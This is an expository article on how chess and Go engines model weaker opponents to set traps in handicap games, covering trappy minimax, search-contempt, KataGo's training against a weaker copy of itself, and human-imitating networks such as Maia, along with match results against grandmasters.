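The program can include itself as one of the opponent types, which gives some weight to the reply that ordinary search expects. In bao, giving this type any weight made the method better than opponent-model search with a single model. In some settings it also beat ordinary search by a small but significant margin. But the program had unlimited time in these tests, and the extra computation grew exponentially with search depth.

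Contrary to Donkers's expectation, the probabilities that predicted the opponent's moves most accurately were not the best. A more accurate model could win fewer games, probably because the weight on the program's own type also guards against the program's own mistakes.

No tournament program had used either method by 2003, according to Donkers. Programmers adapted their programs to opponents by hand, for example by choosing openings that an opponent had handled badly. The Deep Blue team had help from grandmasters who studied Kasparov's games.

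### Trappy minimax

A person has no evaluation function that a programmer could copy. In a paper on "trappy minimax" (IEEE symposium, 2006), Gordon and Reda instead used the program's own shallow searches as a stand-in for human judgement. They defined a trap as a reply that looks good to the opponent in a shallow search but turns out badly in a deeper one.

Many programs search to a depth of one ply, then two, then three, and so on, so they have scores at several depths. For each of the opponent's replies, the trappy program compares the score at full depth with a summary of the shallower scores, such as their median. It converts the gap into a rating from 0 to 1 of how deceptive the reply is. It then multiplies this rating by the profit, which is how much better off the program would be after that reply than after the opponent's best one.

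In Gordon and Reda's example, a program searches to ten plies, and the best reply to one of its moves leaves it at +6. Another reply leaves the program at a median of −6 in the shallower searches but at +12 in the full search. The formula rates this reply's deceptiveness at 0.79. The profit if the opponent chooses it is 12 − 6 = 6, so the trap is worth about 4.75. The program scales this down to a bonus of at most a quarter of the guaranteed score, or 1.5 here, which can be enough to lift the move above one that guarantees +7.

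Gordon and Reda tested this in Othello against people on Yahoo! Games:

| Version | Wins | Draws | Losses | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary minimax | 39 | 2 | 9 | 1680 |
| Trappy minimax | 40 | 1 | 9 | 1702 |

The two versions' results differ by one game, and the versions played different people. Ablett's forum thread *TrappyBeowulf* discusses a student project that added the method to a chess program. In it, another programmer objected that nobody could draw a conclusion from such numbers.

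The program set 198 traps. People fell for 61, found the best reply to 34 and made some other inferior reply to 103. So people usually went wrong, but most of their mistakes were not the ones the program had predicted. Gordon and Reda do not report how often people chose an equally tempting bad reply when the program was not setting traps, so it is unclear how much the method added.

The same programmer in Ablett's thread also raised a technical problem. Most chess programs calculate an exact score only for the best move and establish only that the others are worse. Getting the shallow scores that the method needs may therefore require extra computation.

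### Why deeper search gives up its traps

A tree search like AlphaZero's sets some traps without an opponent model if the search is short, because it values a move by an average that includes visits to bad replies made before the search found the good ones.

A longer search improves the opponent's simulated replies as well as the engine's own moves. In the example of moves A and B, suppose the search has visited the position after B ten times. Seven of those visits went through the natural mistake, because the network's policy rates it as a likely reply. B's average is then 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 60%, or about 43%, and the engine chooses B over A. With more visits, the search finds that the right reply is better for the opponent and shifts towards it. After 1,000 visits, 950 of them through the right reply, B's average is about 5%, and the engine goes back to A.

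According to Joshi, Leela's developers found that a longer search helped in odds games up to a point, after which Leela began to play like an engine in a normal game. They therefore limited the search to about 800 positions per move for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. The limit is lowest for the largest handicap, presumably because a side without its queen depends most on its opponent's mistakes. The odds networks can manage with so few positions because their policies already favour suitable moves.

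H. G. Muller described a similar case for classical engines in Ablett's thread. A deeper search may show that the planned move loses a queen, and that the only way to avoid this is to give up a rook at once and lose slowly. The engine may then do better to play the planned move anyway, since the opponent may not look far enough ahead to find the winning reply.

### Search-contempt

Joshi's search-contempt, published in April 2025, keeps improving the engine's own play as the search gets longer but stops improving the opponent's. On the engine's turns, the search chooses which move to visit by Leela's usual rule, which scores each move by its average value plus a bonus that favors likely moves with few visits.

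On the opponent's turns the search follows the same rule until the replies in that position have had a total of $N_{scl}$ visits. It then stores the number of visits to each reply $a$ in position $s$, written $N_{scl}(s,a)$, and stops updating these counts. From then on it picks replies at random, with probability

$$\Pr(a \mid s) = \frac{N_{scl}(s,a)}{N_{scl}}$$

however good or bad they turn out to be.

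With $N_{scl} = 10$, the search in the example above keeps sending 70% of its visits through the natural mistake. If the values after the two replies stay the same, B is worth about 43% after both ten visits and 20,000. In a real search those values change, because the engine keeps looking for better ways to punish the mistake or to survive the right reply. A very high $N_{scl}$ gives ordinary search, and a low one keeps the opponent's replies close to the move probabilities the network gives before any search.

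This is close to Iida's model of an opponent who searches less deeply than the program. Like trappy minimax, it favours positions where a short search misjudges replies that a long search judges correctly. But it compares the two within one search tree, at each of the opponent's turns, and needs no separate bonus.

Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search, wins | Search-contempt, wins |
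|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Ordinary search improves up to 800 positions and then loses most of that gain, while search-contempt keeps improving. The pattern fits the explanation well, but Joshi doesn't identify the opponent or give the number of games or the value of $N_{scl}$. A setting that suits one fixed opponent may also be less effective against others.

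Joshi reports that Leela's odds bots gained about 150 Elo against people online, and the project's page gives a range of 100 to 200. If the table's percentages are treated as scores, search-contempt gained about 160 Elo at 800 positions, and at 20,000 positions it was about 365 Elo above ordinary search at its best. The online figure is much closer to 160, but it combines several handicaps, and Joshi doesn't describe the games behind it.

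Search-contempt can choose a losing move when the opponent is stronger than it assumes. Joshi shows this in a self-play game of ordinary chess with $N_{scl} = 5$ and 1,000 visits per move. White had a rook move that kept the position level, with a value of 0.0. The engine pushed a pawn instead, because five visits to the resulting position made it look slightly favourable. That position was actually losing, with a value of −0.82.

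Joshi's main proposal is to train networks on such games, since they are full of positions that the network misjudges. At normal settings, almost all self-play games were draws. At $N_{scl} = 1$, there were more than 2.5 decisive games for every draw.

Search-contempt with $N_{scl} = 5$ also won a 100-game match in ordinary chess, with 37 wins, 46 draws and 17 losses. But the engine with ordinary search chose its moves partly at random, as engines do when they generate training games, so the match doesn't show that search-contempt is stronger in normal competition.

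### Splitting the search

Leela's odds bots adopted search-contempt in February 2025, and their developers have since changed it. They discussed the changes in December 2025 in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a forum thread started by Kaufman, who runs the bots and tunes their settings. Kolby McGowan, another developer, explained that a low $N_{scl}$ caused blunders because the engine relied on the opponent to miss simple replies.

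The newer version divides the search into two parts. One searches normally, which prevents most of these blunders. The other keeps sampling from the frozen replies, and its share grows as the search goes on. The effect is similar to Donkers's mixture of opponents, in which some of the weight stays on the reply the program itself considers best.

The old problem partly remains. McGowan wrote that the search "eventually refutes itself" and stops trying for tricks. This probably happens because the normal part of the search keeps finding the right replies, and its results affect the values that the whole search uses.

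In the current version, both sides' moves come from the same search tree. One possible remedy comes from an attack on the Go program KataGo. On the opponent's turns, a network that imitates people would run its own small search and choose a reply without access to the main search's results.

### Where the predicted mistakes come from

With an ordinary Leela network, search-contempt has no information about how people play. The frozen replies come from the early search of a very strong network, so they include few human mistakes in positions that are easy for the network. In an endgame like the one Ponomariov lost to Carlsen, if the network's policy strongly favours the drawing move from the start, nearly all the early visits go to that move, and the simulated opponent still defends correctly after they are frozen.

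The odds bots use other networks, which McGowan explained are trained on games between an engine with a missing piece and a network that imitates people. The odds network therefore learns human play for one side and odds play for the other, so the replies that search-contempt freezes start from predictions of what a person would do. Kaufman adds in the thread that he decides which changes to the search to keep mainly by playing against networks trained on human games.

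## Training against a weaker copy: handicap play in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 board, and the one who controls more of it at the end wins. Black moves first, so White receives a few extra points, known as komi, usually 6.5 or 7.5. When the players are unequal, the weaker one takes Black and begins with two to nine stones on the board. White would then presumably lose against correct play, as in an odds game of chess, and has to rely on Black's mistakes. But Go has a score, so a player who is behind knows roughly by how much and can try to catch up a few points at a time.

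### Imaginary points

Tree-search programs before DeepMind's AlphaGo made little use of the score. They evaluated a move by simulating many partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins. When a program played White in a high-handicap game, it lost almost all of these simulated games whichever move it tried. Baudiš (2011) blamed a low signal-to-noise ratio for the programs' "unstable and unreasonable results" in such positions.

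A formula from Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, shows the size of the problem. It gives the chance of winning as

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(m + x)}}$$

where $m$ is the expected final margin in points, $x$ is any bonus added to it, and $\beta$ is larger when the margin is more certain. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and White can choose between a move that leaves it 40 points behind and a better one that leaves it 37 behind. The program plays 1,000 simulated games after each:

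| Bonus for White | Wins after the worse move | Wins after the better move | Difference | Typical random error in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 2.4% | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |
| 40 points | 50% | 57.4% | 7.4 points | 2.2 points |

Without the bonus, the program can easily pick the worse move by chance. It would need about twelve times as many games to tell the moves apart as reliably as it can with the bonus.

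With dynamic komi, a Go program adds imaginary points to its own score inside its search until the game looks roughly even. It removes them as the real game goes on, because it eventually has to win without them. Althöfer's note on the method's history also covers a version in which a person adjusted the komi by hand. Baudiš's thesis on the Go program Pachi, *MCTS se sdílením informací*, lists dynamic komi among the changes that improved Pachi's results against other programs.

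SAI builds the idea into a neural network that predicts both $m$ and $\beta$. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how far the search moves the chance of winning towards 50%. At 0.5, a position with a 2% chance gets enough imaginary points to look like 26%. At 1, SAI treats every position as even and plays for every available point. Morandin and colleagues report that on a small 9×9 board, SAI recovered from very severe disadvantages against weaker opponents. It also beat a professional-level player after giving away six extra points.

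Dynamic komi helps the program tell good moves from bad ones again, but it contains no information about the opponent, so the program still judges moves as if it were playing an equal. A program that starts 40 points behind and plays calm, correct moves may lose by 35 if Black also plays well. This matters less against weak players, who steadily lose points without much pressure. KataGo, an open-source program that considers the score as well as the chance of winning, was popular online for handicap games before it had any special training for them, according to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*.

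### Eight times the search

David Wu, KataGo's creator, added training against a weaker copy to a new run of the program. He described the method in *KataGo new run*, a forum thread he started in January 2020 under the name lightvector. KataGo learns from self-play, much as AlphaZero does. In a small share of the games, one side searches up to eight times as many positions per move as the other. The side that searches more starts at a disadvantage, through either handicap stones or a komi that favours the opponent. An extra input to the network indicates which side has more search.

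From these games the network first learns that the side with more search wins more often than the position alone would suggest. It also learns that this advantage is larger in messy positions than in simple ones. If $V(s,r)$ is the stronger side's expected result from position $s$ with $r$ times as much search as its opponent, the useful quantity is

$$V(s,8) - V(s,1)$$

The stronger side gains by steering toward positions where this difference is large, and the weaker side gains by avoiding them. The policy learns to suggest moves that serve these aims. Leela's contempt setting estimates a similar difference with a formula and does not change the policy. KataGo learns both the difference and the policy from actual mismatched games, so it should need less search to find an aggressive move.

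The user turns this on with the setting `playoutDoublingAdvantage`, which counts doublings, so a value of 3 means eight times the search. According to the release notes for KataGo version 1.3, the engine then plays much more aggressively and may even overplay a little.

In a handicap game, KataGo examines Black's replies as thoroughly as White's moves, and only the network's input changes with the side to move. The search therefore predicts solid replies that avoid trouble, though these may lose a point or two. Black's mistakes enter only through the forecasts of how the rest of the game will go, whereas search-contempt puts them into the search itself.

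The same network plays both sides, which Wu thinks is important. If the stronger side finds a trick that works too well, the weaker side learns from the same games to avoid it, and the trick stops working. This leaves a general way of using extra search, which is more likely to help against an unfamiliar opponent than a memorised trap.

Within days, Wu saw KataGo's openings change. Self-play programs often invade the corners early at the 3-3 points, three lines in from each edge, and at high handicaps KataGo used to begin by doing this in all four corners. The new version stopped doing so, although it still often played 3-3 invasions in even games. Wu guessed in the thread that these invasions settle the corners too quickly and make the game too easy for a weaker opponent. Players who looked at the sample games were impressed but disagreed about how badly Black had played in one of them.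 Nobody in the thread measured how much the training improved KataGo's results against people.

### An opponent that cannot learn

Training against a frozen program removes the pressure that Wu describes. Researchers from MIT, UC Berkeley and the safety organisation FAR AI trained an adversary to beat KataGo. *Champion Model Is No Go*, a summary of the work, explains that the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Any weakness it found in the copy therefore remained throughout training. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) reports that the adversary's win rate was over 99% against KataGo without search and over 97% against a version with some search.

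In FAR AI's *Human games*, Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, played a later, stronger version of the adversary once with each colour and won by 65.5 and 36.5 points. This version had trained for 545 million steps and could reliably beat KataGo at settings well above human strength. An earlier adversary lost to Wang by more than 250 points in both games.

This is close to what the theory predicts. A best response only has to play well in the positions that its particular opponent allows, and KataGo allowed positions that a beginner would not.

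The researchers note one flaw in the comparison, which is that the adversary had a poor model of Wang, a novice. Its search relies on predicting its opponent's replies, and it predicted Wang's using KataGo with a search of a single position. They expect that the adversary would have lost even with an accurate model, because it also did badly against other versions of KataGo. They didn't test this, but the size of the defeats makes it plausible.

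Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without help from a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on the KGS server, and also beat that bot after giving it nine handicap stones. FAR AI says that a top human player with nine stones would almost never lose to anyone. The strategy also worked against Leela Zero, a different program, so the weakness was common to several programs even though the adversary's skill was specific to one.

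Wu has since added many examples of the relevant positions to KataGo's training. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he says KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of them correctly, but nobody knows how to remove the weakness entirely. Developing this sort of exploit requires millions of games against an unchanging copy of the opponent, which no human player can provide.

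### What a weaker copy gets wrong about people

KataGo's unequal training assumes much less about its opponent, only that the opponent searches less. Wu finds it interesting that this training works against people at all. To some extent, weaker humans misplay the same positions that KataGo misplays with little search. The overlap is surprising because Wu puts the weak copy above most strong amateurs, even with a short search.

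Wu regards this training as a relatively minor part of KataGo. The method doesn't adapt to a particular opponent or reflect many habits that nearly all people share. Wu thinks KataGo still plays handicap games too "honestly" and doesn't take into account what weaker players find hard. Wu is fairly confident that professionals and top amateurs would do better than KataGo when giving more than six stones to much weaker players, even though KataGo is stronger in normal games. Wu bases this on watching games and has no hard data for it. Wu says anyone who wants a strong handicap bot for use against people should start by modelling human play from the millions of games available online.

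The gap is much smaller for top players, about two stones at tournament speeds by Wu's estimate. In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, in a three-game match against KataGo. Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

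The match wasn't a proper test of the unequal training. The Go teacher Nate Morse, whom the game designer Frank Lantz interviewed in *go lives*, says that KataGo played with its handicap features turned down. Still, the second game shows a problem with training against a weaker copy. Shin kept the game simple for himself by steering one corner into a long and notoriously complicated sequence, which used up a large part of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. Morse says that Shin already knew the right moves from studying with KataGo. A copy of KataGo with little search would have to work them out during the game, so training against one would probably make the sequence look dangerous for Black.

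In the first game, KataGo made a very unusual third move, and Shin reacted in a way that has no counterpart in self-play. By Morse's account, he took the move as a sign that the program was choosing moves to exploit him instead of the best ones, became too defensive, then tried to make up for it by starting a fight and lost. Morse had also thought at first that the handicap setting was on.

### A network trained on human games

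The human model that Wu recommends as a starting point has existed since July 2024, when KataGo's developers released a network that predicts human moves. It was trained on many games by players of different ranks and periods. KataGo's *Extra Networks* says it can also predict how players would play in handicap games. It could therefore estimate how likely a player of Black's rank is to miss the right reply in a given position, which the unequal training doesn't measure.

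The network's suggested uses instead include estimating a player's rank and helping teachers choose which mistakes to review, by showing which ones a slightly stronger player would have avoided. According to the notes for KataGo 1.15.0, there had been little experimentation by the time of release. A later version, 1.15.2, came with a configuration that uses the human data to shape KataGo's own moves, combining the network with search to produce very strong play in a partly human style.

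Nobody seems to have published a handicap program that uses the human-imitating network to predict its opponent. Such a program would draw Black's replies in the search from that network, or train White against it, much as chess developers have done with similar networks. Go programmers have had networks of this kind for years. A participant in the forum thread *KataGo v1.15.x* points out that the Go programs Crazy Stone and Zen had good ones before AlphaGo appeared.

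The network's predictions would need some checking before a program used them to set traps. Hsueh and Ikeda, in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, compared ways of turning the network's probabilities into moves. The usual methods are to always play the most likely move or to sample in exact proportion to the probabilities, but a compromise between the two came closer to the strength they wanted. Play also became more human-like when they adjusted each move's probability for its distance from the previous move, so the raw probabilities apparently don't fully reflect how people respond to the last stone. Such errors would matter to a program that sets traps, because it depends on the probabilities of particular mistakes, many of which are rare.

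## Training chess networks against imitations of people

Leela's odds networks for chess train on games against imitations of people, so they can apparently learn only the human habits and mistakes that the imitations reproduce. Go still seems to lack a program of this kind.

### Networks that predict human moves

An ordinary engine predicts people badly, even at reduced strength. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) tested versions of Stockfish limited to different search depths, and they matched only 33% to 41% of the moves that people made. The same paper introduced Maia, a set of nine networks built like Leela's, each for one rating band between 1100 and 1900. Maia learns from games that people played on Lichess. Its training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce

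$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(a_i \mid s_i, r_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the move a person made in position $s_i$ and $r_i$ is the rating level. AlphaZero's training pulls the policy towards the moves its search preferred. Maia's pulls it towards the person's move, good or bad. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, reported that Maia predicted up to 53% of moves, against about 43% for versions of Leela.

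Later versions of Maia use one network for all ratings, with both players' ratings as inputs. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier networks on 884,049 positions from blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. Allie, a network from another group, processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text.

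| Network | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia, nearest rating band | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Dziwniel and Lu (2026) report the newest figures in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, for a similar network given access to the players' clocks. On recent games filtered in the same way as Maia-3's test, it matched 57.9% of moves, compared with 57.5% for Maia-3. On a wider set that included faster and slower games and time trouble, it matched 56.8%, compared with 55.5% for Maia-3.

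No network can come close to predicting 100% of human moves. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position.

### What the imitations leave out

Maia-3 has no information about the clock, and its training data leaves out every move after a player first drops below 30 seconds. This removes the moves people play worst. In Dziwniel and Lu's data, the average loss per move rose from 60 centipawns with plenty of time to 136 with less than 5% of it left.

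The researchers also trained two networks that differed mainly in whether they received the clock time as input. In severe time trouble, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the network with the clock on 11.4%, and the network without it on 9.5%. When the researchers gave the network with the clock a false reading that showed plenty of time, it blundered on 9.0% of moves in the same positions. A network without the clock therefore plays too well in the positions where a real opponent is most likely to blunder.

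The course of the game also matters. In *Otter*, Tarun Kumar S (2026) gave a small network the last 20 moves and found that this raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points over the position alone. Adding the clock raised it by another 2.4 points. Maia-3 uses the previous seven positions, and Monroe and colleagues found no significant gain from going back further. None of these networks has an input for fatigue or for how many games a person has just lost.

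Maia also uses a player's rating in place of information about that individual's play. Carlson (2026) reports in *Matilda* that earlier researchers gained four to five percentage points by retraining Maia on a single player's games, but they needed at least 5,000 games from that player. Maia Chess, the project's website, describes a newer method that needs only 20 games.

Individual style seems to matter less than calculation in predicting the moves of the very best players. On blitz moves by people rated above 3000 on Lichess, Carlson raised the match rate from 60.1% to 66.1% by combining a version of Maia-3 with Stockfish's evaluations. Adding each player's style gained another 0.2 points. The evaluations helped most where Maia-3's top prediction had a tactical flaw and the person had avoided it. Grandmasters may therefore avoid traps that work against imitations of them.

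Training data for this level is also unreliable. Carlson found that engine accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules made up 76% to 98% of the unfiltered data above 3000, so a network trained on that data would largely imitate engines.

A network can correctly predict a person's mistake without modeling why the person made it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions in which Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting and finds the best move at a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every rating setting.

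The researchers retrained only the final layer of Maia-2, which turns the network's internal activity into moves. At the lowest skill settings, the share of best moves rose from 14% to 83%. So when Maia-2 predicts that a novice will overlook a threat, the network usually still represents that threat, though the novice may not have seen it.

### From contempt to odds networks

Leela's odds bots at first used standard networks with contempt, which Kaufman says was the whole method for about the first year. This worked for knight odds, but the bots played worse when they started without more pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* says the network had particular trouble with missing bishops, as it seemed to "hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected the resulting pawn weaknesses. Such positions are probably rare in self-play, and contempt could only rescale the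 network's forecasts, which were already wrong.

*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) announced the first dedicated odds network in November 2024. The developers had continued training an existing Leela network on knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine that emulated strong human play.

The team first used imitations made by other people, which Kaufman lists as Maia 1900, Maia 2200, Elite 1 and Elite 2, and then began making its own. Maia 1900 belongs to the 2020 generation, whose rate of matching human moves is about five percentage points lower than Maia-3's.

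McGowan, who has generated many of the games, explained the procedure in Kaufman's thread. The current odds network, or any other Leela network, plays a piece down against the imitation. The two never switch colours, and training uses the moves of both. The team started with about 100,000 games per network and now often uses 400,000 or more. The number is this low because training starts from a strong network. Kaufman expects that starting from scratch would take millions of games. Joshi says AlphaZero needed 44 million.

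### A different policy for each colour

White always gives the odds in the training games, so the colour to move also identifies the player. The network therefore learns odds play on White's turns and the imitation's play on Black's. The missing piece alone would not be enough to identify the engine, because White can win material back. KataGo's unequal training instead uses an extra input to tell the sides apart.

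When a person wants to play White, a modified version of Leela swaps the colours before passing the position to the network.

The split changes what the search expects. Suppose White can offer a piece. Taking it loses for Black, and White's expected result is then +0.6. A quiet retreat refutes the idea, and White's expected result is −0.9. The numbers below are invented, but they show what happens if the search samples Black's replies according to the policy:

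| Policy on Black's turn | Takes the piece | Retreats | White's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Leela network | 10% | 90% | −0.75 |
| Odds network | 70% | 30% | +0.15 |

If White's best alternative is worth −0.5, the engine offers the piece only when it uses the odds network. An ordinary search would soon shift its visits to the retreat, whichever policy it used. Search-contempt prevents that shift, so it benefits a lot from a policy that has learned how humans reply.

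The forecasts change as well. If $\sigma$ is the engine's strategy, $h$ is the imitation's, and $z$ is the result for White, the two kinds of training lead the network to forecast

$$v_{\text{self-play}}(s) \approx \mathbb{E}[z \mid s,\ \sigma \text{ against } \sigma] \qquad v_{\text{odds}}(s) \approx \mathbb{E}[z \mid s,\ \sigma \text{ against } h]$$

KataGo's unequal training builds the opponent's mistakes only into the forecasts, while the odds networks build them into the policy as well. The Leela Chess Zero project reports that the odds network finds reasonable moves with a shorter search than contempt needed, so one graphics card can handle more games at once.

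Repeating the process with each new network pushes White's play towards a best response to $h$. The imitation doesn't learn, so in principle White could find a blind spot that no person shares, as FAR AI's adversary did with its frozen copy of KataGo. This risk is probably limited because the training is short, the starting network is already strong, and the developers sometimes use more than one imitation.

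### A queen down and level

The queen-odds network that the developers released in November 2024 evaluates its starting position as completely equal, while an ordinary engine would evaluate it as hopeless. The network's evaluation may well be an accurate forecast of the training games, since it means that Leela and the imitation of a human player would score about the same from that position. The forecast holds only for opponents of about the imitation's strength, and the network does not take the opponent's rating as an input.

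If the opening goes slightly badly and Leela's forecast falls to −0.1, a draw by repetition scores higher than playing on, even against someone Leela would usually beat. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela often allows early repetitions for this reason, and that weaker players accept them while stronger ones play on.

The network is also unsuited to playing or analysing normal chess. White has a queen more than in the training games, so the network would presumably predict an easy win for White in a level position. For Black, it would suggest moves that a fallible person might play. Further training changes the parameters that the original network used to evaluate positions, and nothing in the odds games preserves its original evaluations.

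This may also matter late in an odds game, because a bot that has won back its material is playing nearly normal chess. In December 2025, the Leela Chess Zero project reported that its rook-odds bot now searches more positions once it is no longer objectively lost. The extra search may make up for some of what the network has forgotten.

### Moving a network to another handicap

The developers have often used a network at odds other than the ones it was trained for.

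| In use from | Network trained for | Where the developers used it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Knight odds | At first, all four bots |
| November 2024 | Queen odds | Queen odds until July 2025, and several missing pieces |
| About December 2024 | Knight and rook odds | Knight, bishop and rook odds |
| July 2025 | Rook odds | Most combinations of missing pieces that leave the queen |
| July 2025 | Queen odds | Queen odds |
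| December 2025 | Queen odds, from a larger Leela network | Queen odds |

The July 2025 rook network did not beat the existing one at rook odds. But *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that it was about 100 Elo stronger than the queen-odds network when Leela started without two knights, two rooks or similar combinations. The bot that gives a queen in return for a knight also uses a rook-odds network, according to *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026).

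Much of what these networks learn applies to any handicap. The Leela Chess Zero team had already noticed that the best contempt settings hardly changed with the size of the handicap. They took this to mean that the main task was always to play a reasonable opening and avoid forced exchanges.

Avoiding exchanges helps the odds bots against any opponent, not only people. Kaufman (2025) explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4 against anyone. He was disagreeing with a user who argued that the bots choose the "trickiest" moves and would probably do less well against engines. Kaufman thinks the odds bots are also clearly better than normal engines at giving odds to traditional engines, though by a smaller margin than against imitations of people. If so, some of the gain comes from learning to play with less material, and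 the rest from learning how people go wrong. Nobody seems to have measured how much comes from each.

Training for one handicap carries over only partly to another. According to Leela Chess Zero's account of the Jerusalem event, Leela does much better without its queen than without both rooks, though that may change once someone trains a network for two-rook odds.

### Choosing what to keep

Training improves a network's results against imitations of human players. A separate process, which also relies mainly on tests against these imitations, determines which networks, search changes and settings reach the public bots. Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs most of these tests and writes the opening book, so human judgement also shapes the bots directly.

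The networks play people afterwards, mostly as a check. In 2024 the first knight-odds network played on Lichess under a development account before the main bot adopted it. When the queen-odds network changed in July 2025, Kaufman wrote in Restrepo's thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that the new version was not yet clearly stronger, though on balance the evidence pointed to a small gain against both human-like bots and people. The larger network of December 2025 gained about 50 Elo against bots, and Kaufman thought the early results against people showed a similar or larger gain.

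Imitations of people make it easier to compare two versions of a bot because they can play both under identical conditions. A gain of 50 Elo raises an even score to only about 57%, and detecting it reliably takes roughly 400 games with each version. The bots played well over a thousand games a day in 2025, which is enough, but their human opponents differ in strength and choice of time limit, and learn from one game to the next.

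Training against imitations works only if the gains carry over to games against people. Kaufman says there is little difference between giving odds to a person rated 2500 and giving them to a bot that would score evenly with that person in normal chess. That is encouraging, but it concerns overall results, and Stockfish at reduced depth can also match a person's results without making the same mistakes. If the imitations used for training and testing share an error, such as playing too well in time trouble, a network adapted to that error will pass the test, and only the games against people could expose the problem.

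The imitations learn from real people's games. Neither Kaufman nor McGowan mentions training an odds network on the bots' own games against people, and neither rules it out. By December 2025 the queen-odds bot alone had played almost 700,000 games, more than the team has generated for any one network. Unlike the imitations, those games would show how people respond to this particular engine with the clock running and after many earlier defeats.

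## How the odds engines have scored against people

Leela's odds bots have beaten some of the world's best players at blitz while starting without a knight or a rook. Slower games have been closer, and a well-prepared grandmaster comfortably beat an early version of the knight-odds bot. The table lists the main results. The engine is Komodo in the first row and Leela in the rest. A time limit of 15+10 means 15 minutes for the game plus 10 seconds for each move. Bullet games give each player about a minute, blitz three to five minutes, rapid 10 or 15 minutes, and classical an hour or more.

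| Date | Handicap | Time limit | Opponent | Score, engine first | Engine's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Knight | 15+10 | David Smerdon | 1–5 | 17% |
| March 2024 | Knight | 5+3, later 3+2 and 3+1 | David Navara | 3–7 | 30% |
| 2024 | Knight | 15+10 | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15–3 | 83% |
| January 2025 | Knight | Classical | Joel Benjamin | 3.5–4.5 | 44% |
| January 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | Fabiano Caruana | 8.5–0.5 | 94% |
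| May 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | Hikaru Nakamura | 14–2 | 88% |
| June 2025 | Rook | 3+2 | Hikaru Nakamura | 9.5–4.5 | 68% |
| November 2025 | Rook | 90+30 | 17 players in Jerusalem | 22–9 | 71% |
| March 2026 | Queen for knight | 3+1 | Jeffery Xiong | 14–20 | 41% |

### Knight odds, from Komodo to a trained network

Ordinary engines did badly at knight odds. Komodo, the 2019 computer world champion, lost 5–1 to Smerdon, a semi-retired Australian grandmaster. *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds* calls it the first formal match of its kind in rapid chess. Smerdon writes in *Knight Slays Dragon* that he gave the piece back almost immediately in the first game, which Komodo then won easily. He won the other five. *Man vs. Machine*, a preview of Komodo's next match, attributes his wins to solid play, well-timed exchanges and endgames with an extra piece.

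A later version, Komodo Dragon, did little better. Marcogio9 gives its combined record in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters as 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses, a total that may include the Smerdon match. Kaufman, in *GM Lenderman vs Dragon, two pawns and move Rapid*, put Dragon's performance rating in rapid games at this handicap in the low 2400s, roughly the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster. A performance rating is the rating that would predict the same score against the same opponents.

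Leela played Navara in March 2024, when the bot still relied on contempt and a standard network. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, reports that in the previous month it had scored 92% without its queen's knight against Lichess players with an average rating of about 2,400. Navara, rated 2688, won six games, drew two and lost two. He had played through more than 250 games by hand, worked out simple opening set-ups, and set himself five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple and quiet, avoid technical weaknesses, and watch the clock. He won the first two games easily at 5+3, then shortened the time limit twice to give the bot a better chance. Both of his losses came in the shorter games.

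Later that year a network trained for knight odds played 18 unofficial rapid games against Lenderman. It won 14 and lost two.

The first classical match was in January 2025, against Benjamin, who had worked for IBM at the time of Deep Blue's 1997 match with Kasparov (Naphth 2025, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*). Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew five (Kaufman 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*). Both of his wins came in the first two games. After the third, the team raised Leela's search from 20,000 to 30,000 positions a move, which still took only about a second and a half, and Leela did slightly better than Benjamin in the remaining five. Kaufman allows that this could be a coincidence. Over the whole match, Leela scored evenly without its king's knight and struggled without its queen's knight.

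### Blitz against the best players in the world

A day after the Benjamin match ended, Caruana, then second in the world rankings, played nine blitz games against the same bot and managed one draw.

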